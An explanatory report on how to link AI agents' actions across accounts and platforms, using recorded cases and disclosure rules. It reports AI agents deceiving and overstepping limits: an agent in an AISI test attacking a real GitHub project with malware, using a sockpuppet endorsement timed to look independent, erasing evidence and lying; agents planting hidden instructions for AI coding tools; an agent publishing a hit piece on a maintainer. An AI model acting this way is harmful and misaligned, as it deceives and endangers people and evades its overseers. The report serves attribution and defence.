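# Linking an AI agent's actions across accounts, repositories and platforms

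## Accounts, agents and operators: what has to be linked

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and tools such as a browser, an email client or a code editor to act over many steps. A single agent can write code, post comments and send email under several names on several websites. Linking means judging that two accounts or actions belong to the same agent, or have the same person or organisation behind them. This problem already arises in open-source software, where maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to accept code from strangers they know only by account name.

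Suppose Ines maintains a small library for handling dates. An account called kestrel-dev sends her a pull request, a proposed code change that maintainers can accept or reject, and she rejects it because it would break older programs. Two hours later, kestrel-dev posts a long rebuttal. That evening pmarsh, an account new to the project, comments that the bug is real and the fix looks right. The next morning, a blog post signed "Dana Holt" describes the library as badly run, citing the rejection as its main evidence.

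A moderator who checks each of these contacts alone will find little wrong (a contact is one action that reaches a person, such as a comment, an email or a blog post about them). Contributors argue with rejections every day, users speak up for fixes they want, and people are free to criticise a project on a blog. None of the texts contains a threat or an insult. But a moderator who reads them in sequence, knowing that one party produced them all, will see that each follows the rejection within a day, pushes towards reversing it, and makes it a bit more unpleasant for Ines to hold her position. If one party is behind them all, the endorsement also deceives her, because its value lay in coming from somebody else. The pmarsh account is then a sockpuppet, an account that poses as an independent person while someone already in the discussion controls it.

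Trajectory-level detection judges the whole sequence of contacts instead of each contact alone. It depends heavily on the link, because a detector can score a sequence only after somebody has decided which contacts belong in it. The same texts from three unconnected people would be ordinary criticism, which Ines should probably listen to. The example is plausible, since AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has reported an agent that created fake online identities to pressure a maintainer into approving malicious code.

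### The parts and how they fit together

An account is a login on one platform, such as a code host, a blog service or an email provider. A persona is the name, biography and manner that an account presents to others. The public sees the account and the persona. A model is the trained network that produces the text, and a model provider is the company that hosts a model and logs agents' calls to it. An agent is a model plus instructions, tools and usually some stored memory, set up to do a piece of work. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and memory. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its task. Operators usually also have an account with the model provider, through which they pay for model calls and which nobody on the code host sees.

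Accounts, agents and operators don't match up one to one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a sockpuppet agent that keeps up many apparently independent accounts. It adds that a single operator runs many agents at once, and that one task can spawn several agents and sessions. Several agents can also share one credential. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run their agents on shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that identifies a program to a service, so agents that share one look like a single client. The figure describes companies and may not apply to a hobbyist's agent on a code host. The same survey notes that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances.

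Models and hardware don't correspond one-to-one with agents either. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper by Beckmann and Butlin on which parts of an AI system could count as one mind, describes conversations that switch from a standard model to a reasoning model partway through. Successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in different states, and a single chip serves many conversations at once. An operator can also replace the model while keeping the instructions, memory and accounts.

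Ines therefore learns very little about how many operators there are by counting accounts. The three names she has could belong to one operator or three, or to four if two people share the kestrel-dev login.

### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks "who is behind this account?" may want to know whether an AI is using it, which tool or model the AI is, whether it is the same agent as before, or who operates the agent. Each question requires different evidence, and answering one rarely settles another.

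Whether an account is an AI is often the easiest question to answer and the least useful for linking. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib could say that an AI agent had published an attack on him, although its owner was unknown. If Ines learned that kestrel-dev and pmarsh were both AIs, she still wouldn't know whether they were connected. A patient person with two accounts could also do everything in the example by hand.

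Knowing the tool or model helps only slightly more. Regular users sometimes feel that an unfamiliar text is "so Claude". In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) proposes that they are recognising a manner, a recurring way of responding, but leaves it to future experiments whether people can pick it out once the familiar catchphrases are gone. A human parodist or a rival model can reproduce the manner, and Claude can drop it on instruction. Even if the identification is correct, Claude has a great many users, so the fact that kestrel-dev and pmarsh both write like Claude is weak evidence of a link, about as strong as two emails both being sent from iPhones. A difference in tools doesn't rule out a link, since one operator can use two models.

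It is harder to tell whether an agent is the same one as before. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines an agent's identity as whatever stays the same over time about the thing one has designated as the agent, so the answer depends on that designation. Behaviour alone is not enough to establish this. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether deployed agents keep to a declared profile, but it states that this does not prove that two runs belong to the same security principal, the party that a computer system treats as the source of an action.

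Identifying who operates an account is attribution, which means naming the tool, agent or operator behind an action. Attribution is a stronger claim than a link, because an investigator can be quite sure that two accounts have the same controller without knowing who the controller is.

Trajectory-level detection depends on establishing whether the contacts come from the same agent or the same operator, and often doesn't require a real name. If Ines learns that one party controls kestrel-dev, pmarsh and the Dana Holt blog, she can discount the endorsement and read the contacts as one campaign. The code host can act on both of its accounts together. A name matters when she wants somebody to switch the agent off or wants to take them to court.

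Even a sound link does not establish what the operator intended. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-retention agent that is instructed to reduce cancellations, discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates into harassment its operator never asked for. The recipient gets the same messages whether or not the operator intended them, so the detection stands, but it would be wrong to call the operator a harasser on that evidence. A link is also less informative when the operator is large. Two teams in a large company may run agents that comment on the same project without knowing of each other. The agents do have the same operator, but that is almost no evidence of pressure. For operators of that size, it is more useful to ask whether the contacts serve the same task.

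### Thin and thick identity

The distinction between operators and agents has a counterpart in law. In *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability for harm by AI agents, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) separate "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identification ties every action of an AI to a human principal, the person or firm on whose behalf it acts. They compare it to the rules that make banks verify who their customers are. Thick identification sorts AI systems into separate, lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. They want thick identity because they expect that human principals will often be unable to foresee or prevent what their agents do, so the law will have to penalize the agents directly.

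They explain what thick identity must track with a story about twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's misdeeds, and the law has to treat them as one. The number of agents depends on how the twins' goals are related, since there are two bodies in both versions.

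Thin identity is close to the question of who operates an account, and thick identity to the question of whether it is the same agent, but neither match is exact. A lawyer needs thin identity to lead to a person who can pay damages, whereas Ines only needs to know that two actions share a principal. Two difficult cases show how far the concepts help her.

The first case is an agent that its operator shuts down on Monday night and restarts on Tuesday with the same memory files, including a note that Ines rejected its code. The restart creates a new agent instance, but the operator is the same, which is enough to link the two under thin identity. Under thick identity they also count as one agent, because Arbel and colleagues look for continuity in the pursuit of goals, and the memory files preserve the goal. They concede that this standard does not specify how much an agent can change and still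 be the same agent, so a restart with a new model and rewritten instructions would be less clear.

Philosophers who start from conversations would disagree about whether the restart produces a new individual. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a memory thread, and on a generous reading the files continue that thread. Beckmann and Butlin count the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on a single conversation, among the three strongest candidates for being one individual. If the virtual instance is the individual, a Tuesday run that opens a fresh conversation looks like a new one. Ines doesn't need to settle this, because Tuesday's instance acts on Monday's grievance and its contacts therefore belong in the same history.

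A stranger could, though, copy an agent's memory files and run them on another machine. The copy may pass any behavioural test of whether it is the same agent, but it has a different operator. Inferring a shared operator from the behaviour would then create a false link, which joins accounts that have different operators.

The other case is two copies that share a model but no memory. Otsuka and colleagues note that two deployments of the same weights (the numbers that training fixes in a model) have the same identity at the level of the model, even if they behave differently. This shared identity is no reason to link them. If two strangers each run a copy for their own purposes, there are two principals with two sets of goals, so it is a mistake to treat the copies as one party.

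Suppose instead that one operator tells both copies to get the pull request merged. Thin identity joins them, and thick identity probably does too, since success by either copy satisfies the goal of both. Thick identity would not join them if each copy wanted to be the one that succeeds, which Arbel and colleagues call an indexical goal. kestrel-dev and pmarsh could be such a pair. They never need to exchange messages, because the operator's instructions already coordinate them, so an investigator who looks only for communication between the accounts will miss the coordination.

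If the operator gives the copies unrelated tasks, they are still linked under thin identity but not under thick identity. The thin link is correct, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone is pressuring Ines.

In practice the operator seems the better target. Arbel and colleagues list the limits of observation among the obstacles to thick identity, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. An investigator has to infer goals from conduct, whereas somebody usually has records that bear on who controls an account. Those records can still be hard to get, and operators have a motive to keep them that way. Arbel and colleagues also observe that people who risk liability for what their AIs do will prefer, other things equal, that nobody can trace the actions back to them.

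### Who holds which evidence

Several parties hold the records, and no one other than the operator has all of them. Chocron and colleagues call the central part of this problem the observability gap. Outside parties that deal with the agent see its actions but not the model calls behind them, while the model provider sees only the calls.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see | What it can help to establish |
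|---|---|---|---|
| Person contacted | Text and timing of each contact; public names and profiles | Login records, model calls, the operator | Whether the contacts would amount to pressure if one party sent them |
| Platform | Activity and network traffic of accounts on its own site | Accounts on other sites; the provider account behind an agent | Whether two accounts on its site have the same controller |
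| Model provider | Input, output, time, session and provider account for each call | The agent's actions on other sites, its tools, and any rewriting of content before the call | Which provider account made the calls behind a contact |
| Operator | Instructions, memory, tools and the agent's own logs | Little, though it may never have looked | Whether one agent or one task lay behind all the contacts |

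In the example, the code host has records for kestrel-dev and pmarsh, and another company has those for the Dana Holt blog. The model provider may well have logged the drafts of all three texts under one provider account. But it has no reason to connect them with Ines, and even if she complained, it would have no efficient way to find the right session among all those running at the time. If the operator runs a model on its own hardware, there are no provider logs to search.

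Even large companies have this problem. In 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the company to contact.

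They acknowledge that human attackers leave the same gap, and that investigators can close it in a single case with platform records, payment trails and legal process. But they doubt anyone can keep doing this as agents multiply, since every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. A break-in at a major company will get one, but a quarrel over a date library almost certainly won't, so Ines has to work mostly from public text and timing, plus whatever the code host is willing to check.

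## Recorded cases where accounts and agents did not match

In July 2026 an AI agent under test at AISI did much of what the accounts in Ines's example do. It opened one account on GitHub, the largest code host, to propose a change, and another to vouch for the change. Other participants saw what looked like two strangers agreeing. AISI could show that both accounts belonged to one agent because it ran the agent and had kept the transcripts. In other cases, several agents used one account, one agent worked across several sites, or one person registered many agents.

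### One agent, several personas

AISI tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. It challenges agents to find a protected piece of data on a cyber range, which is a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two ranges across 122 runs and seven models. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, was used in 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

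Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and a single GPT-5.6 Sol run took the other two. That appears to leave nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43, or about one in five. This proportion is not a reliable measure of how often such actions occur, because most of the 19 came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, and some later runs built on what earlier ones had left behind.

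The order of events in the worst run comes from AISI's technical report, INC-2026-07-28-01, which Willison (2026) quotes and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* summarises. The agent searched GitHub for keywords from its challenge and found myNetwork, an open-source project unrelated to the test. The developer's email address used a domain that the agent had also seen in its sandbox's network records. The agent wrongly concluded from this match that infecting the project would give it control of a machine on the range, and it based its attack on that belief.

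An AI agent created a GitHub account, miraholt31, and opened a pull request that looked like a fix for a crash but contained a malware dropper, code that installs a malicious program. It then pursued the same goal by posting a bug report on another project by the same developer, with hidden instructions for AI coding tools, and by emailing two developers under invented names.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, which miraholt31 denied. According to The Record, the agent rewrote its code history to remove the evidence and claimed that it had included the malicious content by accident. Another account, lbrandt-dev, then joined the discussion, claiming to be a myNetwork user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and miraholt31 thanked it for the "independent verification". According to AISI's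 summary of the model's reasoning, the agent planned for the endorsement to appear a few minutes after the rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". AISI also found that the agent considered continuing under a new identity.

None of this planning was visible on GitHub. Demir later told Reuters, in remarks SC Media repeats, that he hadn't realised he was arguing with AI agents. He said the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

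The people on GitHub stopped the attack without making the link because they could test the code. The false endorsement still unsettled a careful reviewer for a while. A false endorsement would probably have more effect in a dispute like Ines's, which is about compatibility, because running the code in a sandbox won't settle who is right.

AISI, the operator, linked the accounts to the agent using transcripts that recorded what it had done under each name, so no one had to compare writing styles or posting times. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff found the pull request and terminated every run within an hour of the alert. At most about three days had passed since the first unauthorised action. AISI concedes that general monitoring led to the discovery and that the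 evaluation itself was not monitored as it ran.

GitHub had less information to work with, and the agent had passed its sign-up and network checks more than once. GitHub suspended an account over malicious repositories, and the agent appealed. AISI notified GitHub of the activity before publishing its report on 4 August, and GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service.

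### What the replays add

Correctly linking miraholt31 and lbrandt-dev leads to AISI, which never instructed the agent to deceive anyone. On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the extent to which the behaviour came from the model.

Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point in the transcript and let it continue. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These figures measure how often a model attacks once a run has reached that point, but they don't estimate how many fresh runs would reach it. Anthropic also pointed out that the evaluation had disabled safeguards included in its general-release models. It had made a similar point in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

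When a run grows too long for a model to take in at once, the software replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the internet's replies, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

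With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, this result depends on how the question was worded. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two of Anthropic's Opus models still showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

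Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's behaviour as "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours the conclusion that lets it continue the task over the one the evidence supports. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid justifications the researchers found were for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. They think the bias comes from training that favours finishing tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

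To test whether the incident was a one-off, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Each model had a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and they counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or fewer, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Since the six models that tried come from two companies, this kind of conduct is weak evidence of which model is behind an account.

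I would be wrong to treat these percentages as rates for agents in ordinary use, and the researchers give several reasons for caution.

 

In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have acted differently from how it would on the real internet. Newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which could explain their low rates just as well as a real improvement could. Much of the analysis also relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

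When Mythos 5 didn't deliver an attack, its stated reasons were mostly practical barriers. In one simulated run, it could get neither an email address nor a GitHub account. Sign-up checks therefore seem to matter, even though the agent in July passed them. This conclusion is tentative because a simulator decided whether each attempt succeeded.

### Several agents, one account

AISI's tests also produced the reverse case, in which different agents used the same accounts. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI reported that agents in later runs found and used them. According to Willison's description of the technical report, the agent in the run that attacked myNetwork also posted a fake bot message for the next agent to read, claiming that the pull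 request was approved and waiting to be merged.

An account that passes from one agent to another like this looks to other GitHub users like one contributor with a continuous history, since the name, profile and past contributions stay the same. AISI could tell the agents apart because it had a transcript of each run, which its staff reviewed over the hours and days after 28 July. Anyone without those transcripts probably could not have done so with confidence.

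AISI operated all of these agents, so an investigator could correctly have attributed everything under the account to one operator. Because of the handover, however, attributing it all to one agent instance would have been wrong. An investigator who made that mistake could expect the account to remember an earlier conversation and misread a failure to recall it as evasion.

The messages were public. If one contained enough information to log in, an agent with a different operator could also take over the account. The account's name would stay the same but its operator would change, so a link based on the account alone would be false.

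### One agent, several sites

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib for a small performance improvement. Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer mentioned in the previous section, closed it under a policy that requires a human who understands the change. The account replied with a link to a blog post by "MJ Rathbun" that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that the agent had researched his code contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him.

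In this case, the agent immediately linked the two sites itself by posting the blog's address, which contained the GitHub account's name. An agent trying to get people to read its complaint has a reason to connect its accounts openly, whereas lbrandt-dev was useful only while nobody connected it to miraholt31.

It took longer to establish that an agent was responsible. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the profile had a suspicious row of crustacean emoji, which often refer to OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh said in an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he knew an agent could be responsible but wasn't sure at first.

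Shambaugh asked for forensic tools, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh published the data on The Shamblog the following week. It showed 59 hours of continuous activity at regular intervals, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The blog post appeared eight hours into that period.

Hardly anyone could keep that up by hand for 59 hours, so the log is good evidence of automation. It is weaker evidence that the post was automated, because the post took only an hour or two of that time. Shambaugh accepts that somebody could have been steering the agent for part of the period. He also plotted its activity by time of day, but thought the result mostly reflected when American users were awake, because the agent so often replied to them. The same problem would affect any attempt to infer an operator's time zone from an account that mainly replies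 to other people.

To find the operator, Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test establishes control of the accounts while letting the operator stay anonymous. The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and showed control by publishing on the agent's blog.

The operator said that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they had switched it between models from several providers. Shambaugh reports on The Shamblog that, as a result, no single company saw everything the agent was doing. A complaint to any one provider would have uncovered part of that activity at most.

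After the operator was found, it was still unclear who had decided on the attack. The operator denied having ordered the post or read it in advance, and said they usually gave short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". They also published the file that set the agent's personality, which included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent had posted a matching file, except that some lines at the end were missing. The match may not be independent corroboration, because the operator could publish on the agent's blog and may have posted both copies.

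Shambaugh, whom the post attacked, estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He based these figures on informed judgement rather than a formula. The agent's own statements were of little use, because in one comment it said both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself.

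It would also be easy to falsely link the agent's operator to RATHBUN, a cryptocurrency that somebody created within an hour or two of the story going viral. The coin gave its creator a motive to keep the quarrel going, but Shambaugh thinks unrelated opportunists are more likely to have made it. He also found clues to the operator's location and demographic, but declined to publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

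Socket, a software security company, reported in February 2026 that a GitHub account named "Kai Gritun" had opened 103 pull requests to 95 repositories in about two weeks. The account's profile did not disclose that Kai Gritun was an AI agent, but the agent disclosed this in an email to Nolan Lawson, an open-source maintainer who works at Socket. The email offered the agent's services and cited its accepted contributions as credentials.

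A maintainer who saw one of the pull requests had no reason to know about the other 102 or the email. The GitHub activity was public, though, and anyone could count the pull requests from the account's profile. Lawson's email, which came about two weeks later, revealed that the account was run by an agent. Nothing in the case suggests the kind of pressure that Ines faced. But the agent built a reputation with people who didn't know it was an agent, and then used that reputation elsewhere.

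### One operator, many agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found an exposed Moltbook database. Moltbook advertised about 1.5 million registered agents, and the database listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

Visitors to the site could see the agents but could not see their owners in the same way. Without the database, they might have assumed that a thread with dozens of participants involved dozens of independent systems. Registration records linked the agents to their owners. The platform had held these records from the start and exposed them by mistake.

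The average of 88 may be misleading, because a few people who registered agents in bulk could account for most of the total. Some registered agents may also never have posted, and some agent accounts may be run by humans. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, though he notes that it's unclear how much of this was people prompting their agents and how much was more manual.

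AISI's tests are a smaller example with better records, since one operator ran all 122 attempts. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also shared an operator. In both cases the agents were working on closely related tasks, so it made sense to consider their actions together, whereas two Moltbook agents with the same owner may have nothing else in common.

### A precedent with accounts presumed to be human

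The tactic of using invented supporters to pressure a maintainer is older than these agents. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools that many Linux systems include, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone. In 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. In spring 2022, other accounts, including Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work and in early 2024 released versions containing a hidden backdoor.

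Each complaint on the mailing list was unremarkable on its own, since Collin had himself acknowledged that he was short of time. The accounts did not attract wide suspicion until nearly two years later, after Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, announced on 29 March 2024 that he had found the backdoor while investigating unusually slow logins.

Investigators then reread the old messages, knowing the outcome. The complaining accounts had little or no history elsewhere, pushed for a change that benefited Jia Tan, and fell silent once it was under way. A shared operator is therefore likely, but this is inferred from the accounts' conduct, and no records like AISI's transcripts confirm it. Most observers presume that people, perhaps a team, ran the accounts, but nobody has publicly established who they were.

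## Rules that require bots and agents to identify themselves

If operators declared which accounts they run, an investigator would have little left to infer. Platforms, open-source projects and legislators all have rules that call for some form of declaration, but most of these rules reveal only that an AI took part, or which tool it was. Few reveal who the operator is, which Ines would need to know to tell whether kestrel-dev and pmarsh have the same operator.

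### GitHub's terms of service

GitHub's terms, in effect since 27 April 2026, allow software to act on the site as long as a human is responsible for it. Only a human may create an account. A person may also set up a machine account, which exists only to perform automated tasks. Its owner must accept the terms, give a valid email address and take responsibility for whatever the account does. Several people may direct one machine account, so even a compliant account doesn't show who gave a particular instruction.

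GitHub also allows each person or company only one free account, plus one free machine account. If one operator holds both kestrel-dev and pmarsh as free accounts and lets an agent do everything on them, both are machine accounts in practice, and the operator has one too many. If the operator writes as kestrel-dev by hand and uses the agent only for pmarsh, the accounts are within the limit, although the operator still deceives Ines through pmarsh. The limit covers only free accounts, so it may not stop an operator who is willing to pay.

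The owner declares little, and declares it to GitHub rather than to the public. A real name is optional for a free account, and the account terms don't require a public label on a machine account or a public link to its owner, so Ines could read both profiles and learn nothing. She can still ask GitHub to check whether the two accounts break the limit, without having to show that anyone has pressured her. GitHub would need its own login and network records to answer her. The rule on human sign-up didn't stop AISI's agent.

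Some agents are easier to recognise because they act through GitHub Apps, which are add-ons that a repository's owner can install. An app posts under a login ending in "[bot]", and GitHub displays a bot label beside it. The login identifies the tool and usually the company that makes it, but not the customer using it. For example, the coding agent Devin posts as devin-ai-integration[bot] for its customers in general, so an investigator who treated that login as one party would wrongly link many unrelated customers. Other agents post under their user's ordinary login, where GitHub shows no bot label.

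GitHub did not change these identity rules when it responded to the flood of AI contributions in early 2026. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, by Ashley Wolf, lists controls that let maintainers restrict pull requests to established collaborators, turn pull requests off, or temporarily limit certain users' activity. It also describes possible requirements for submitting a contribution, such as a link to an existing bug report. None of these measures requires disclosure. The strictest setting would have kept kestrel-dev's pull request from reaching Ines, but it would also have blocked every honest newcomer, and it would not have affected the Dana Holt post, which is on another site.

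Wolf also mentions Vouch, a project by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto in which contributors can take part only after trusted maintainers vouch for them. This makes it harder to contribute from a new account like pmarsh. It would have been less effective against Jia Tan, who earned a maintainer's trust through two years of useful work.

### Wikipedia's named operators

English Wikipedia has the most demanding rule of the platforms considered here, though it wrote the rule for bots much simpler than today's agents. Its bot policy, as worded in May 2024, requires a bot to have its own account, a name that makes the automation obvious, and a user page that prominently identifies the operator's account. The policy classifies the bot as an alternative account of its operator, so the link between the two, which an investigator would otherwise have to establish, is public from the start.

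The operator also needs approval for each task and must file a public request describing what the bot will do. Members of a Bot Approvals Group usually let the bot run a short supervised trial before deciding. Any administrator can block an account that performs automated tasks without approval. A bot that makes edits at other users' request normally has to name the user behind each edit, and it must verify that user by a method that is hard to fake.

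The approval request makes the declared link more reliable because the link then comes from both the bot's account and the operator's. A bot's page could name an uninvolved editor as its operator, but that editor would have had to file the request. Shambaugh's test with the unique key worked on the same principle. The policy identifies the operator only by their Wikipedia account, which is enough for linking even though the account can be pseudonymous.

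In March 2026, the case of an agent called TomWikiAssist showed how badly the policy fits an agent that picks its own work. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account wrote several articles, which volunteers flagged as AI-generated on 6 March. It then admitted to being an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, and said so on its user page. An editor still blocked it because, as IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) explains, it was operating without approval. An agent needs that approval even if it discloses that it is an AI.

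TomWikiAssist probably could not have obtained approval. The procedure calls for a precise description of a task, but this agent chose its topics as it went along. The policy also bars bots from most unsupervised edits that call for human judgement. It says operators should not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot, but TomWikiAssist spent much of its time answering such messages from its own account.

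About a week after the block, the agent gave the full name of a person it said was its operator. This caused a problem for the editors, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another user's real identity, and they couldn't tell whether the agent had the right name or had invented it. The Wikipedian contacted the person believed to be the operator but had no reply by publication. An agent's own statement about its operator is weak evidence without some confirmation from the operator's side, as the contradictory comment in the matplotlib case also suggests.

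The agent then complained about the editors on a blog and on Moltbook, writing as "Tom". As with crabby-rathbun, nobody had to investigate to connect the accounts. The agent's openness on one site also led the editors to its code history on GitHub, where one of them found evidence that the operator had changed the code between two attempts to stop the agent.

Editors get much less information from an agent that hides what it is. On 19 March they reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and was connecting through residential proxies, services that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. It disclosed nothing and went quiet. According to ForkLog, a Wikipedia administrator said editors had been lucky that TomWikiAssist was open, since others have an interest in concealing that they are agents.

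Wikipedia has also tightened its rules on AI text, but these rules govern content. Under the guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch. The March 2026 version forbids using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One exception lets editors use a model's suggestions to improve their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own (Reporters' Lab, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The guideline does not require editors to declare AI use, and a violation shows only that an account used AI.

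### What open-source projects ask for

A platform's terms cover every repository on it, but each project can add its own conditions. The projects below require a human to take responsibility for a contribution, but differ in how much that person must declare.

Matplotlib, whose maintainer closed crabby-rathbun's pull request, relies on keeping a human in the loop. Its *Contributing guide* bars contributors from posting a model's output as comments and requires anyone who uses AI to help with code to understand the change and be able to defend it. In February 2026, developers of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, began voting on whether to copy Matplotlib's generative AI policy word for word. The mailing list of NuttX (2026) records one developer's suggestion to soften the paragraph on bots and agents so that the project could ban people for bad uses but still allow good ones.

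The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a library that much of scientific Python depends on, forbids agents from writing code and submitting it autonomously. A human must check the code and open the pull request. The policy also tells contributors not to let AI speak for them in discussions, except for translation and grammar. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, a package for analysing data from X-ray facilities, follows NumPy's and specifies that the pull request must describe which technology the contributor used and for what part. It also bars AI from the project's easiest tasks, because their value is in what a person learns by doing them.

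Under the *AI Usage Policy* of JabRef, a reference manager, contributors should name the AI tools they used in the pull request description. The policy provides sample wording, including a statement that Claude helped debug a failing test and that the contributor reviewed and tested the fix. Contributors may use AI for explanations, debugging and review, but not to write an entire pull request.

In its documentation, the Linux kernel project asks anyone who used an AI coding tool to add an "Assisted-by" line with the tool and model version to the commit message, which describes a change to the code. Every commit also needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The certificate they agree to dates from 2004, long before coding agents, and an AI agent may not add the line.

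| Project | What a contributor must declare, and where | What the declaration reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | No standard label; a human has to understand the change | Nothing directly |
| silx, following NumPy | The AI technology and the part it was used for, in the pull request | Tool |
| JabRef | The AI tools used, in the pull request description | Tool |
| Linux kernel | Tool and model version, plus a human's sign-off, in the commit message | Tool and a responsible person |

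Only the kernel's rule links the tool to a person. Two commits with the same sign-off have a declared link, which a maintainer can find by searching the code history. But the sign-off is a line of text that anyone can type, and it covers only code, so an account that only praises a patch, as pmarsh did, doesn't need one.

Rules that ban agents also need to define "agent", since most projects run their own automation. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches coding and data skills, bars contributions by agents, as well as automated tools that publish reviews without human approval. It exempts its own automated workflows if they are non-agentic, but an operator could reasonably be unsure whether a particular script is agentic.

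### Two disclosure laws

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, is the most relevant law. It places several duties on different parties, including providers, which the Act defines as those that develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious from the circumstances.

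Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. For systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from the same year, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking duty. It did not postpone the duty to inform people.

The duty to inform probably covers an agent's comments to Ines, because the agent is conversing with a person. It is less clear whether the duty covers a pull request that contains only code, since submitting code may not count as interacting with a person. The marking duty covers text, but Article 50 doesn't mention source code, and it exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Even if the marking duty applies, the mark may disappear when somebody copies the code into a new file.

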